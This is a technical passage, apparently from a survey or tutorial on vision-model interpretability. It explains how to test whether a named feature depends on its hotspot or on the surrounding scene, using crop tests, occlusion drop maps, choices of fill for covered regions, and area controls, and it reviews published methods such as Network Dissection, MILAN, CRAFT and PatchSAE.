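Showing an object alone helps establish whether a background helps or hinders recognition. In Davenport and Potter's data, fitting backgrounds seemed to help when compared with unfitting ones, but comparison with objects shown alone indicated that both hindered recognition, fitting ones less. Similarly, a feature that fires at 8 on a dog in a park and at 5 on the same dog in an office might be gaining from the park or losing from the office. If it also fires at 8 on the dog alone, the office is lowering the response. A blank background may itself help a network by giving the object a clean outline, as it did for people. A mottled background like Davenport's can check for this because it keeps some of the clutter without supplying a scene.

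*Helpful and misleading context should be tested as separate conditions.* The office and the blank canvas both lack a park, but the office also provides evidence for other things. Palmer's look-alike objects suggest a sharper test, which places an object that only resembles the target where the target would be expected. If a "loaf" feature responds to a mailbox in a kitchen but not to the same mailbox in a street, the kitchen is contributing to a wrong interpretation. Biederman's violations suggest another test, which keeps the kind of place the same and changes only the object's position or size.

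A test of scene context should measure how much the scene alone activates a feature. A network does not deliberate after the image has gone, but a feature can still fire because the scene makes its usual object likely. The counterpart of a false alarm is the feature's activation at the same position when a *different* object is there. This must be measured separately for fitting and unfitting scenes, for the reason that invalidated the 1982 analysis. Hollingworth and Henderson's matched options can be adapted by placing a pig and a chicken in turn on the same spot of the same farm and comparing the "pig" feature's values. The difference reflects how the feature responds to the animal itself, and repeating the pair in a street shows whether the farm increases that difference or only raises both values. Repeating pictures, which worried Davenport in studies with people, does no harm here, because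 a network with fixed weights retains nothing from the previous image.

*Tests should vary how clear the object is.* Context influenced recognition more when objects were small or seen from odd angles, and it affected how people saw the blurred heads and degraded animals because the pixels alone were ambiguous. A feature tested only on its strongest activations, which tend to come from large, clear examples, may look entirely local but still depend on the scene when the object is small or blurred. Blurring the hotspot in several steps, with and without the surround, would reveal this. The steps should be small because recognition fails abruptly near a minimal crop, and two levels of blur could fall on the same side of the drop and show no difference.

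## Cropping the hotspot: how features get their names and how to test the crop

The simplest test of a feature is to crop the image to its hotspot, run the model on that crop alone, and see whether the feature still fires. Researchers who name features seldom run this test. In most naming methods, a person or a captioning program describes the crop, but the model under study never processes it alone.

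### How an activation map becomes a label

Looking at the images that most excite a unit is an old habit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned it into a measurement for CNNs. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Their features were single channels of a convolutional layer, and for each channel k the procedure is as follows:

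1. Run every image through the network and store the activation map A_k.
2. Find the threshold T_k that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all grid positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid positions with weighted averages of their values.
4. Keep the region M_k where the enlarged map reaches T_k.
5. Compare M_k with the region L_c that people marked as concept c, summing over the dataset:

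IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The channel takes the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

On a 7 by 7 grid, 0.5 per cent is about one position in every four images, so most images contribute no region. Each position stands for a square 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph. Interpolation gives the enlarged hotspot a smooth outline, which makes the map look more precise than it is. The cut-off of 0.04 is also lenient, because if M_k and L_c have the same total size, they need to share only about 8 per cent of it.

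Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. These figures measure whether a label fits what the regions show. A rater who sees grass in all 15 regions will accept "grass" even if the channel activates only when a sheep is nearby. The same regions can also get different labels. For one channel, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and a human annotator wrote "horizontal lines".

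A fixed list of concepts has no name for many things a feature might respond to. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, therefore built MILAN, which writes a free description. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask over the region where the neuron exceeds its 99th percentile. A captioning model trained on human descriptions of such sets proposes candidates, and MILAN ranks each candidate d by

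log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of masked images. The first term is high when d suits these regions, and the second lowers the score of phrases that would suit almost any neuron.

Their opening example is a neuron that is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals. A tight crop of that hotspot would contain grass and no animal, so describing the neuron correctly requires looking outside the mask. But this can also lead to errors. In one of MILAN's reported failures, it ignores the highlighted region and describes the context. The evaluation compared MILAN's descriptions with those of people who had seen the same regions. This comparison can expose a poor description of a region, but it can't show that the region leaves out what caused the neuron to activate.

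Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the regions do not fully characterise a neuron. They formally define a neuron's input as a patch as large as its receptive field, which includes everything that could influence the neuron. In a deep layer, that patch may be the entire photograph, while the displayed mask covers a small part of it.

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, a method for naming features of a model's final representation. Such a feature has one value per image and no activation map, so FALCON chooses where to crop using Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients. For each crop, CLIP picks the five best-matching captions from a large collection. FALCON then scores each word by how well the captions containing it match, averaged over the crops.

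FALCON then looks for images on which the feature is low but the rest of the representation resembles that of the strongly activating images. It captions these without cropping and discards any word that appears in both lists. For one feature, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor", a breed whose coat hangs in cords. The contrast is useful evidence about the label, because if the feature is low on a white dog, a white dog is not enough to activate it. But the two sets of photographs differ in their surroundings as well as their dogs, and CLIP is the only model that processes the crops.

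### Methods that run the pieces through the model

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which works in the opposite direction, starting with pieces of images and finding which ones the network represents similarly. ACE takes about 50 images of a class and divides each into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It stretches every segment to the network's input size, ignoring the original proportions, and records the activations in a late layer. It then clusters similar activation vectors, removes outliers, and treats the resulting clusters as concepts.

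*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) objects that ACE must fill the space around an irregular segment with a baseline value, which can introduce artefacts. CRAFT instead uses rectangular crops, enlarged to the input size. These need no filler but include whatever surrounds the part, so a crop of an ear will also show some of the head.

CRAFT averages each channel over the grid and stacks the results into a matrix A with one row per crop. It then approximates A by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

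A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, expressed as a direction in activation space, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. For the class "chain saw", the crops with the highest amounts seemed to show the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT can also score a full image x, whose averaged activations are g(x), by finding the non-negative u that minimises

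½ ‖g(x) − u Wᵀ‖²

One could therefore compare a concept's amount in a crop with its amount in the photograph the crop came from. This would be close to a crop test, although averaging over the grid would mix the hotspot with everything else in the photograph. Fel and colleagues instead use the full-image scores to draw heatmaps of where each concept appears.

### What researchers use now

Sparse autoencoders have changed which features researchers name more than how they name them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents PatchSAE, which has 49,152 features for the patch tokens of a CLIP vision transformer. To choose reference images for each feature, the paper combines the feature's patch activations into one value per image, for instance by counting active patches. An image with 30 weakly active patches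 can then outrank one with a single very active patch, so the reference images may not contain the strongest hotspots.

PatchSAE displays a feature by multiplying each image patch by the feature's activation there, which darkens the inactive patches. It does this after the model has processed the whole photograph and does not feed the darkened image back in, so the display is not a crop test, although it looks like the input to one.

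Kim and colleagues collected hand annotations for 6,600 features from supervised, CLIP and DINOv2 transformers. They showed annotators each feature's most active patches together with the images that contain them. Whole images alone were often little help for early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch. The researchers report that adding the patches made features much easier to interpret, but this is their impression from working with the displays, and they did not compare ratings with and without the patches.

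They compared SAE features with raw neurons by rating 640 displays per layer without knowing which was which. Both they and 16 non-specialists found the features easier to interpret. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where features often stood for abstract things such as the space between two objects. A crop of that space might show only a bit of wall.

For position detectors they did not rely on crops. They calculated how much a patch's location reveals about whether the feature is active:

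I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of patch positions, f_p is how often the feature is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. If the feature is equally frequent everywhere, every logarithm is zero and so is I. Kim and colleagues counted a feature as a position detector when I exceeded 0.05. It makes sense to run this check before looking at any crops. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so someone looking at the crops of a "top row" feature could easily conclude that it detects sky.

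*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studies CNN neurons, as earlier work did, but feeds crops to the network, as CRAFT does. It cuts each image into crops at 100, 50 and 25 per cent of its size and defines a neuron's concept as the 50 crops that activate it most. Every crop in the definition therefore activates the neuron without the rest of its image.

| Method | What people or programs use to name the feature | Does the model under study process the piece alone? |
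|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | Thresholded regions of full images | No |
| ACE (2019) | Clusters of stretched segments | Yes |
| MILAN (2022) | Full images with masks | No |
| CRAFT (2023) | Enlarged rectangular crops | Yes |
| FALCON (2023) | Crops from a gradient heatmap | No, only CLIP does |
| PatchSAE (2025) | Images weighted by patch activation | No |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Top patches and their images | No |
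| NeurFlow (2025) | Windows of three sizes | Yes |

Even the methods with a "yes" don't compare a piece's activation with the activation at the same place in the original photograph. They show that certain pieces can activate a feature, or that the network represents them similarly, but the feature may still fire in full photographs for another reason.

### Running the crop test

The test makes the missing comparison using three of the four values defined earlier: a(H,S) from the original photograph, a(H,0) from the hotspot alone and a(0,0) from a blank input. Together they give the hotspot's share. For an SAE, one should again also record the score before the threshold.

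A fourth run guards against a false pass by using a crop of the same size from elsewhere in the same photograph, prepared the same way and placed where the hotspot was. If the feature fires at 9 on the hotspot crop and at 8 on a crop of empty road, the activation may come from something both inputs share, such as a sharp-edged square on a blank canvas.

*Enlarging the crop* is the easiest way to prepare it, but this changes the scale. A crop 64 pixels wide grows 3.5 times to fill a 224-pixel input. Stripes 8 pixels apart are then 28 pixels apart, and in a ViT with 16-pixel patches, an ear that was four patches wide is now 14. A feature for fine stripes could stop firing even though the stripes had caused it to fire, and a feature for broad bands could start. Fel and colleagues defend enlargement by arguing that modern models train on crops of many sizes. This is a good reason to expect sensible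 classifications, but the network may achieve them with separate features for fine and coarse stripes. The fine-stripe feature would then wrongly fail the test, and the coarse-stripe feature would wrongly pass it. Ghorbani and colleagues say that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes of scale and proportion.

Enlarging the crop also spreads the hotspot across the whole grid, so it is unclear where to read the result. The best choice is probably the position where the original peak lands.

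*Padding* places the crop at its original size in the middle of a blank canvas. This preserves the scale but moves the content, which matters for any feature that depends partly on position. In a ViT, it can also move the content relative to the patch grid. Kim and colleagues' corner detector fires only when the corner fits inside one patch, so a shift of 8 pixels could stop it from firing even though every pixel of the corner is intact. Moving the crop by whole patches, here multiples of 16 pixels, avoids that problem.

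*Keeping the patches in place* and blanking everything else preserves scale, position and alignment, so it is the best default for testing a single feature. It still leaves an artificial border around the hotspot and an unusually large empty area. In a ViT, blank patches also still take part in attention. Suppose the hotspot's token had an attention weight of 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on the surround. If the weights stay the same, the 0.6 now falls on blank patches. Deleting those tokens instead raises the token's weight on itself from 0.4 to 1, because the weights must sum to 1. In both cases the token receives a mixture it would rarely receive from a photograph.

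A passed crop test is easier to interpret than a failed one. If the hotspot reproduces most of the activation and the control crop does not, the hotspot was sufficient in that image. If the activation disappears, the surroundings may have mattered, or the way the crop was prepared may have disturbed the model. Enlarging, padding and masking disturb the model in different ways, so a feature that fails under all three is much more likely to need its surroundings than one that fails under only one.

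#### How large to make the crop

No single crop size is correct, and a threshold such as Network Dissection's 0.5 per cent is a convention. A more informative test starts at the peak, enlarges the crop in small steps and plots activation against crop width. In an invented example, a "dog ear" feature with a full activation of 10 might reach 8 at 48 pixels, when the crop contains only the ear, and rise little after that. Another feature with the same label might reach 2 at 48 pixels, 3 at 80 and 9 at 112, when the eyes come into view. The second feature depends on the head, and a researcher who tested only the 112-pixel crop would miss this. The steps need to be small because a slight trim can make a large difference, as it does with the minimal crops that people can recognise.

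#### Which images to test

The top images are a narrow sample, and Cao and colleagues list their reliance on the most active pieces as a limitation. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a neuron's activations into five ranges and describe each separately. They chose five because using more ranges mostly repeated the same labels. For a crop test, one could draw equal numbers of images from each range and report the hotspot's share by range.

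Images in which the feature does not fire are just as important. A feature labeled "grass" should fire on grass in general, so the sample should include lawns and football pitches. Hernandez and colleagues' neuron would not fire on these, which would show, without any image editing, that the label leaves out animals. This test extends FALCON's contrast from words to regions by finding places that look like the hotspot but have low activation, then examining how their surroundings differ.

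### Evidence that many features are local

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) came closest to a large-scale crop test in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* They studied the feed-forward layers of vision transformers, which process each token separately. One feature in the fifth layer was active on nearly every patch of a gravel road and inactive on the lizard sitting on it. To test whether such activation maps reflect local content, they took the images that most activated each feature and counted a patch as active if its value exceeded 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing percentage of the active ones. After each step, they ran the image again and measured how much of the original activity remained.

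In every layer except the last, activity fell roughly in a straight line as patches were blacked out. Suppose a feature is active on 40 patches and 20 are blacked out. The other 20 stay active if each patch activates the feature independently, but if the patches depend on one another, some of the remaining 20 should also drop below the threshold, and activity should fall faster than the number of patches. The straight line is therefore good evidence that, for the typical feature on the images that activate it most, active patches do not depend much on one another.

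The linear trend is weaker evidence about the surround. The inactive patches were removed before the line starts, so its shape does not depend on how much activation was lost with them. A feature could lose half its activation at that first step and still decline in a straight line from there. The trend also combines many features, so a minority that depend on context would barely change it.

By contrast, Ghiasi and colleagues show a last-layer feature that responds to shopping carts and is almost equally active all over the image. They also applied the part of the model that normally reads the class token to single patch tokens, without retraining. It classified 75.75 per cent of ImageNet validation images correctly on average, compared with 84.20 per cent for the normal model. So after the last layer, even a patch of ceiling carries much of the information about what is in the picture,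 and the peak of an activation map is a poor guide to where the evidence was. PatchSAE avoids this problem by taking its tokens from the eleventh of twelve layers.

Cao and colleagues found that neurons in the lower layers of CNNs tend to have small windows among their top pieces, and that larger windows become more common higher up. With windows that overlap by half in both directions, an image yields one full-size piece, nine at 50 per cent and 49 at 25 per cent, so about 83 per cent of a neuron's top pieces would be small even if window size made no difference to it. The change from layer to layer is more convincing than the proportion in any one layer, since every neuron draws on the same mix of pieces. This change is consistent with receptive fields growing with depth, but it does not show whether a feature needs a wider view of the same object or needs the scene.

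The annotated transformer features progress similarly, from mostly colours and lines in the early layers to mostly objects and other semantic content in the later ones. Kim and colleagues consider the early layers of ViTs even more tied to individual patches than those of CNNs, and the corner detector is an example.

They also tested curve detectors in the second layer on artificial images with a curve in every patch, varying the angle and curvature. Each detector responded to a particular range of angles, and together they covered all angles. The images contained no scene or object, so these features can fire without either. But the neighbouring patches also contained curves, so showing that one patch is enough would require a test with a single curve on a blank image.

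### How far small pieces go in classification

Some networks can classify whole photographs from small pieces, which may seem to imply that their features are local as well. The best-known example is BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge described in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). They altered a ResNet-50 so that each position in its last grid received information only from a small square of the image. The network computes the evidence for each class at every position and averages it over the image, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images.

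BagNet's features are local by construction, so it doesn't show whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. Ghorbani and colleagues tested an ordinary network, Inception-V3, by scattering segments of the four most important concepts for a class at random on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes they studied, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. Pieces of zebra skin were enough for it to recognise "zebra". For "basketball" the most important concept was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

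Even if scattered texture is sufficient for a network to recognize an object, the network may be able to use other cues too. Baker and Elder removed texture in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Configural Nature of Human Shape Perception* (2022) by using silhouettes of animals. In some silhouettes, they flipped the top half from left to right and joined it neatly to the bottom half, which kept most of the local outline but ruined the overall shape. People became much worse at naming the animals, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. Training or architectures meant to make the networks more like the brain did not produce the human pattern. This supports the view that the tested models rely mostly on local pieces of shape.

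Newer models complicate that conclusion. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made pairs of images from the same set of pieces, arranged to depict a different object in each image. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. Since the pieces are the same, it cannot succeed by adding up what each piece looks like. Scores varied widely across 86 models. BagNet stayed at chance, while transformers trained without labels or with captions, including DINOv2 and versions of CLIP, scored near the top. When Doshi and colleagues restricted how far attention could reach in the high-scoring models, performance collapsed.

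Some current models, including the kinds whose features PatchSAE and Kim and colleagues name, therefore do use the arrangement of parts. But neither result determines what a *given* feature needs, because a class score combines many features. Suppose a score is the sum of ten features, each contributing 1 in the full photograph, and that seven are local and three depend on context. In a collage of pieces, those three contribute nothing and the score falls to 7, which may be enough to keep the label correct. The classifier would then pass the test on small pieces, even though a crop would mislead anyone naming one of the three context-dependent features.

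The inference also fails in the other direction. A model might need the whole arrangement to tell the two anagrams apart even though nearly all of its early features detect edges and textures inside single patches, because later layers work out how these fit together. So DINOv2's success with anagrams is no reason to doubt that a second-layer feature labeled a curve detector is one. Checking that label requires a separate crop test that measures the feature's own activation.

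## Covering the hotspot or its surroundings

A crop test shows whether the hotspot can activate a feature by itself. It can't show whether the feature would activate without the hotspot, because something in the surroundings might also activate it. Testing that requires covering the hotspot, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged, and running the model again. The occlusion test does this for every part of the image in turn.

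### Sliding a cover over the image

Start with one feature, one image x and the grid position p where the activation map peaks.

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the activation a(x) at p.
2. Cover a small square in the top left corner, run the model again and record the new activation at p.
3. Calculate the drop, a(x) − a(x_c), where x_c is the image with the cover at location c.
4. Move the cover a few pixels and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
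5. Plot each drop at the location of its cover. The result is a *drop map*.

A positive drop means that the covered pixels were raising the activation, and a negative drop means that they were lowering it. Recording the score before the threshold is again useful, because an activation of 2 can fall by at most 2, however much evidence the cover removes. A 16-pixel cover that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 × 27 = 729 locations on a 224-pixel image, so the test takes 729 runs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classes the test as an "input modification" method because it treats all the layers before the one of interest as a black box.

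A drop map describes a single grid position across hundreds of altered images, but it is easy to confuse with an activation map because both are heatmaps over the same photograph. For a local feature, the two should peak in the same place. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that is active on grass near animals. Its activation map peaks on the grass, but the drop map for that patch of grass should also peak on the animal.

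*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced this test to find out whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still visible, the predicted label changed to "tennis ball". In two other photographs, the feature map and the class probability depended on different regions. In one, the feature map responded to text on a car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the other, which showed several objects, the feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. Mapping where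 the square lowers the class probability therefore doesn't reliably show which regions a feature depends on.

Zeiler and Fergus added up the feature's activity over all positions, so a fall in one place and a rise in another could cancel out.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used the test to measure how much of an image individual units respond to. They studied a CNN trained to recognise 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with an 11 by 11 square of random pixels in a different location each time. They centred each drop map on the unit's peak, then averaged the maps. The table compares the width in pixels of the resulting region with that of the theoretical receptive field.

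| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

In the last of these layers, the region that affected a unit's response covered about 14 per cent of the area that could have affected it. A network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet had regions of almost the same widths. Zhou and colleagues then used the measured regions to cut out the relevant parts of each unit's top 60 images and asked online workers to name the common theme. Many units in the later layers responded to objects such as beds and lamps, though the network had received labels only for places.

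These widths probably understate the role of context because the maps are averaged across images. The hotspot's own contribution is always at the centre of the shifted maps, so averaging preserves it. But an animal may stand to the left of the grass in one image and behind it in the next, so averaging spreads its effect across the map and makes it fainter. Finding context with this method requires looking at the drop maps one image at a time.

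### Reading the drops

The hotspot and the surround can each be covered or left visible, which gives four combinations. Covering the whole hotspot gives a(0,S) from the first section, the activation with the surround alone. Covering the whole surround gives a(H,0), which is the crop test with the patches kept in place.

| Drop when the hotspot is covered | Drop when the surround is covered | Likely explanation |
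|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The cause is in the hotspot |
| Small | Large | The cause is in the surround |
| Large | Large | The feature needs both, or a threshold makes it look that way |
| Small | Small | Either is enough, or neither matters |

Covering everything separates the two possibilities in the last row.

A drop map can show almost no drop anywhere when either of two regions is enough to activate the feature. For example, a "bicycle" feature might have its hotspot on the front wheel, but its activation might equal the larger of the evidence from the front wheel and from the rear wheel.

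| Covered | Evidence from front wheel | Evidence from rear wheel | Activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Front wheel | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Rear wheel | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A cover the size of one wheel never lowers the activation by more than 1, although the wheels together account for all of it. Someone reading the drop map would conclude that the feature hardly depends on wheels. A small drop means only that the activation hardly depends on the covered pixels *while everything else is visible*.

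Larger covers help when the redundant evidence is close together, as in a patch of gravel or a row of windows. When it is far apart, one has to cover two regions at once, and an image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. A cheaper approach is to remove regions cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues did this for class scores: they repeatedly removed whichever segment reduced the score least, and stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed was still there in 87 per cent of bedrooms, compared with 28 per cent for the wall and 21 per cent for the window. For a feature, one could stop when the activation has fallen by half. What remains is enough to produce the other half, but it may not be the only part of the image that could. In the bicycle example this procedure would keep the front wheel, and the rear wheel would have done nearly as well. (Insertion tests go the other way, adding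 regions to a blank image.)

### What to put in the hole

Covering a region adds information as well as removing it, which the reasoning so far does not account for. A network has no input that means "nothing here", so it processes a black square as a dark object with four sharp edges.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much removing parts of an image distorts a model's predictions, an effect they call *missingness bias*. When they blacked out a random half of the 16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 shifted its predictions towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph with a grid of black squares slightly resembles. With only a quarter of the image removed, the network's wrong answers already had little to do with what was still visible. Its predictions changed quickly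 even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

Covering the region with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Mean colour isn't neutral, but it is still a sensible default for a feature test because it usually contrasts less with the rest of the photograph.

Blurring avoids the sharp edges and did reduce the bias, but it leaves some information in the image. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it. A feature for broad patches of colour might respond just as strongly after blurring, which would show only that it doesn't need fine detail.

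*Inpainting* uses a generative model to fill the hole with realistic content. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that such methods are complex and can add artefacts. Inpainting also makes it harder to separate parts from context, because the generative model itself uses context. If one covers a dog's ear, the model may paint in another ear, so the feature keeps firing and the ear seems unnecessary. If one covers everything except the ear, it may paint in a dog. Averaging the activation over many fillings, known as marginalisation, at least gives the result a clear meaning. The drop in activation then measures what the actual pixels add to what one could have guessed from the rest of the picture, which is a narrower quantity than the hotspot's total contribution.

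With vision transformers, one can instead delete the tokens. Jain and colleagues do this after adding the position embeddings, so only the remaining tokens reach the attention layers. A small ViT tested this way mostly kept its original predictions, even with large parts of the image missing, and its mistakes stayed related to the original label. Blacking out pixels in the same ViT caused more bias than deleting tokens, but much less than blacking out pixels in the ResNet. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further, stating that one can discard tokens without causing any missingness bias.

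Later results don't support so strong a claim. Sridhar and colleagues studied vision transformers fine-tuned on medical images, and show one that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but changes to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and the tumour remains visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on covered and on clean images:

bias = Σ_k P_covered(k) log [P_covered(k) / P_clean(k)]

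This measure of bias is zero when covering leaves the mix of predictions unchanged. On one of the three image datasets, it was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with the mean colour and 0.150 with attention masks that made the transformer ignore the missing patches. Masking attention is close to deleting tokens, and here it removed little of the bias. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows how the bias varies with the architecture and the variety of the data, so it seems best to measure it for the model being studied.

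Their own remedy, a linear correction to the model's class scores fitted on pairs of clean and covered images, reduced the figure to 0.009. It doesn't help with testing a feature, because the network computes the feature before the class scores. Retraining the network on images with holes also reduces the bias, but it produces a different model with its own features, and findings about those may not hold for the original.

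None of these studies measured internal features, which can change even when predictions stay steady. As with the crop test, the practical solution is to use methods that fail in different ways, in this case covering the area once with mean colour and once with blur.

### Controls for area and place

Even with a good cover, a drop in activation is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a hotspot takes up 4 of 196 patches, and each covered patch lowers the activation by 0.03 just by disturbing the network. This disturbance alone lowers the activation by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 when the hotspot is covered, and by 192 × 0.03 = 5.76 when the surroundings are covered. If the full activation is 10, even a completely local feature would seem to depend heavily on its surroundings.

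As in the crop test, the control is to cover a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph. If covering the hotspot lowers the activation by 6 and covering random regions of equal area lowers it by 0.2, the location matters. No other region is as large as the surround, so one can instead cover the surround patch by patch in random order. Any disturbance from the cover itself should build up gradually. If the activation drops suddenly whenever one particular object is covered, regardless of the order, that is much better evidence that it depends on context.

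Jain and colleagues show that covering image regions can give misleading results without a control. They tested LIME, which ranks regions by switching them off in random combinations and fitting a linear model to the results. The usual check is to cover the top-ranked regions and see whether the prediction changes. On the ResNet, the prediction changed about as quickly with a random ranking as with LIME's, so the quick change was not evidence that LIME had found the important regions. On the ViT with deleted tokens, the prediction changed clearly faster with the model's own LIME ranking than with a random one.

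Zeiler and Fergus's original paper has a smaller example. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and calculated a score that is lower when the features change in the same direction from dog to dog. For the right eye, the score was 0.067 in layer 5 and 0.069 in layer 7. For random parts of the dog, it was 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.073 in layer 7. The eye scores alone would not have shown that covering the eye had a much more consistent effect than covering random parts in layer 5, but not in layer 7.

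A random control region with the same area as the hotspot isn't always a fair comparison. If the region happens to be clear sky, blurring it hardly changes the image, so blurring the hotspot can easily have a larger effect. Another part of the same object, with a similar amount of detail, is a fairer control.

### Blurring parts of aircraft

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) ran a test of this kind on SAE features. The classifier, a recent type of CNN called ConvNeXt, identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last 7 by 7 grid and picked eight features whose top patches seemed to show recognisable things, such as landing gear, cockpits, rows of windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature's 50 most active patches, Sharma blurred the patch,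 then the 3 by 3 block of patches around it, and did the same at a random location in the same image. Sharma recorded the feature's activation at the original position, among other measurements.

| Average over eight features | Target patch | Random patch | 3 by 3 target | 3 by 3 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in feature activation | 0.310 | 0.033 | 1.578 | 0.286 |
| Drop in score of the correct class | 0.478 | 0.080 | 4.503 | 1.074 |
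| Predictions that changed | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% |

Blurring the hotspot lowered the activation about nine times as much as blurring a random patch, so the hotspots contain some of what makes these features fire. It is harder to say how much, because the drops can't be expressed as percentages. Sharma reports the features' activations only on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't match the scale of the drops.

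Covering the larger block produced about five times the drop that covering the single patch did. Sharma infers that the evidence often extends over the patch and its surrounding context, and describes some of the features as combinations of a part and its context. This may be right, but the grid is very coarse. A 3 by 3 block covers 9 of the 49 positions, or 18 per cent of the image. A landing gear that straddles two grid squares would give the same result even if the feature responded only to the landing gear and not to its surroundings.

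The individual features support this. For the feature labelled as rear landing gear, blurring the single patch lowered the activation by 0.832, and blurring the block lowered it by 1.807. For the feature labelled as windows on business jets, the drops were 0.132 and 1.625, and even blurring a single random patch lowered the activation by 0.070. Windows come in rows, so blurring one patch leaves other windows visible beside it. The window feature may be as local as the landing gear feature but have the same evidence available in several places, like the bicycle with two wheels.

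The random blocks are also an imperfect control. Sharma chose their centres from the patches other than the hotspot, but a block centred on a neighbouring patch still covers the hotspot. If nothing prevented this, about one random block in six would have covered the hotspot when it was away from the edge of the image. That would inflate the control's drop, so the true contrast may be larger than the table shows. Random blocks that covered only sky would reduce the control's drop and make the contrast look larger than it is.

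All 50 top patches for the landing gear feature came from Boeing 737s. A 737's landing gear may look distinctive, or the feature may represent the landing gear of a 737 specifically, with the network using the nose, tail and engines to identify the aircraft. Blurring the gear can't distinguish these explanations, because the activation should fall in both cases. That would require blurring the rest of the aircraft and leaving the gear sharp, which Sharma's experiment doesn't do. Sharma cropped each photograph to the aircraft's bounding box, so most of the context around the gear was the rest of the aircraft, with little scenery.

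The changes in class predictions are weak evidence about these particular features. When Sharma set a feature to zero everywhere on the grid without changing the image, the score of the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average and no prediction changed. Blurring an area of the image affects every feature that uses those pixels, so the 22 per cent of predictions that changed reflect the combined effect on all of those features.

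### Removing a concept's pixels

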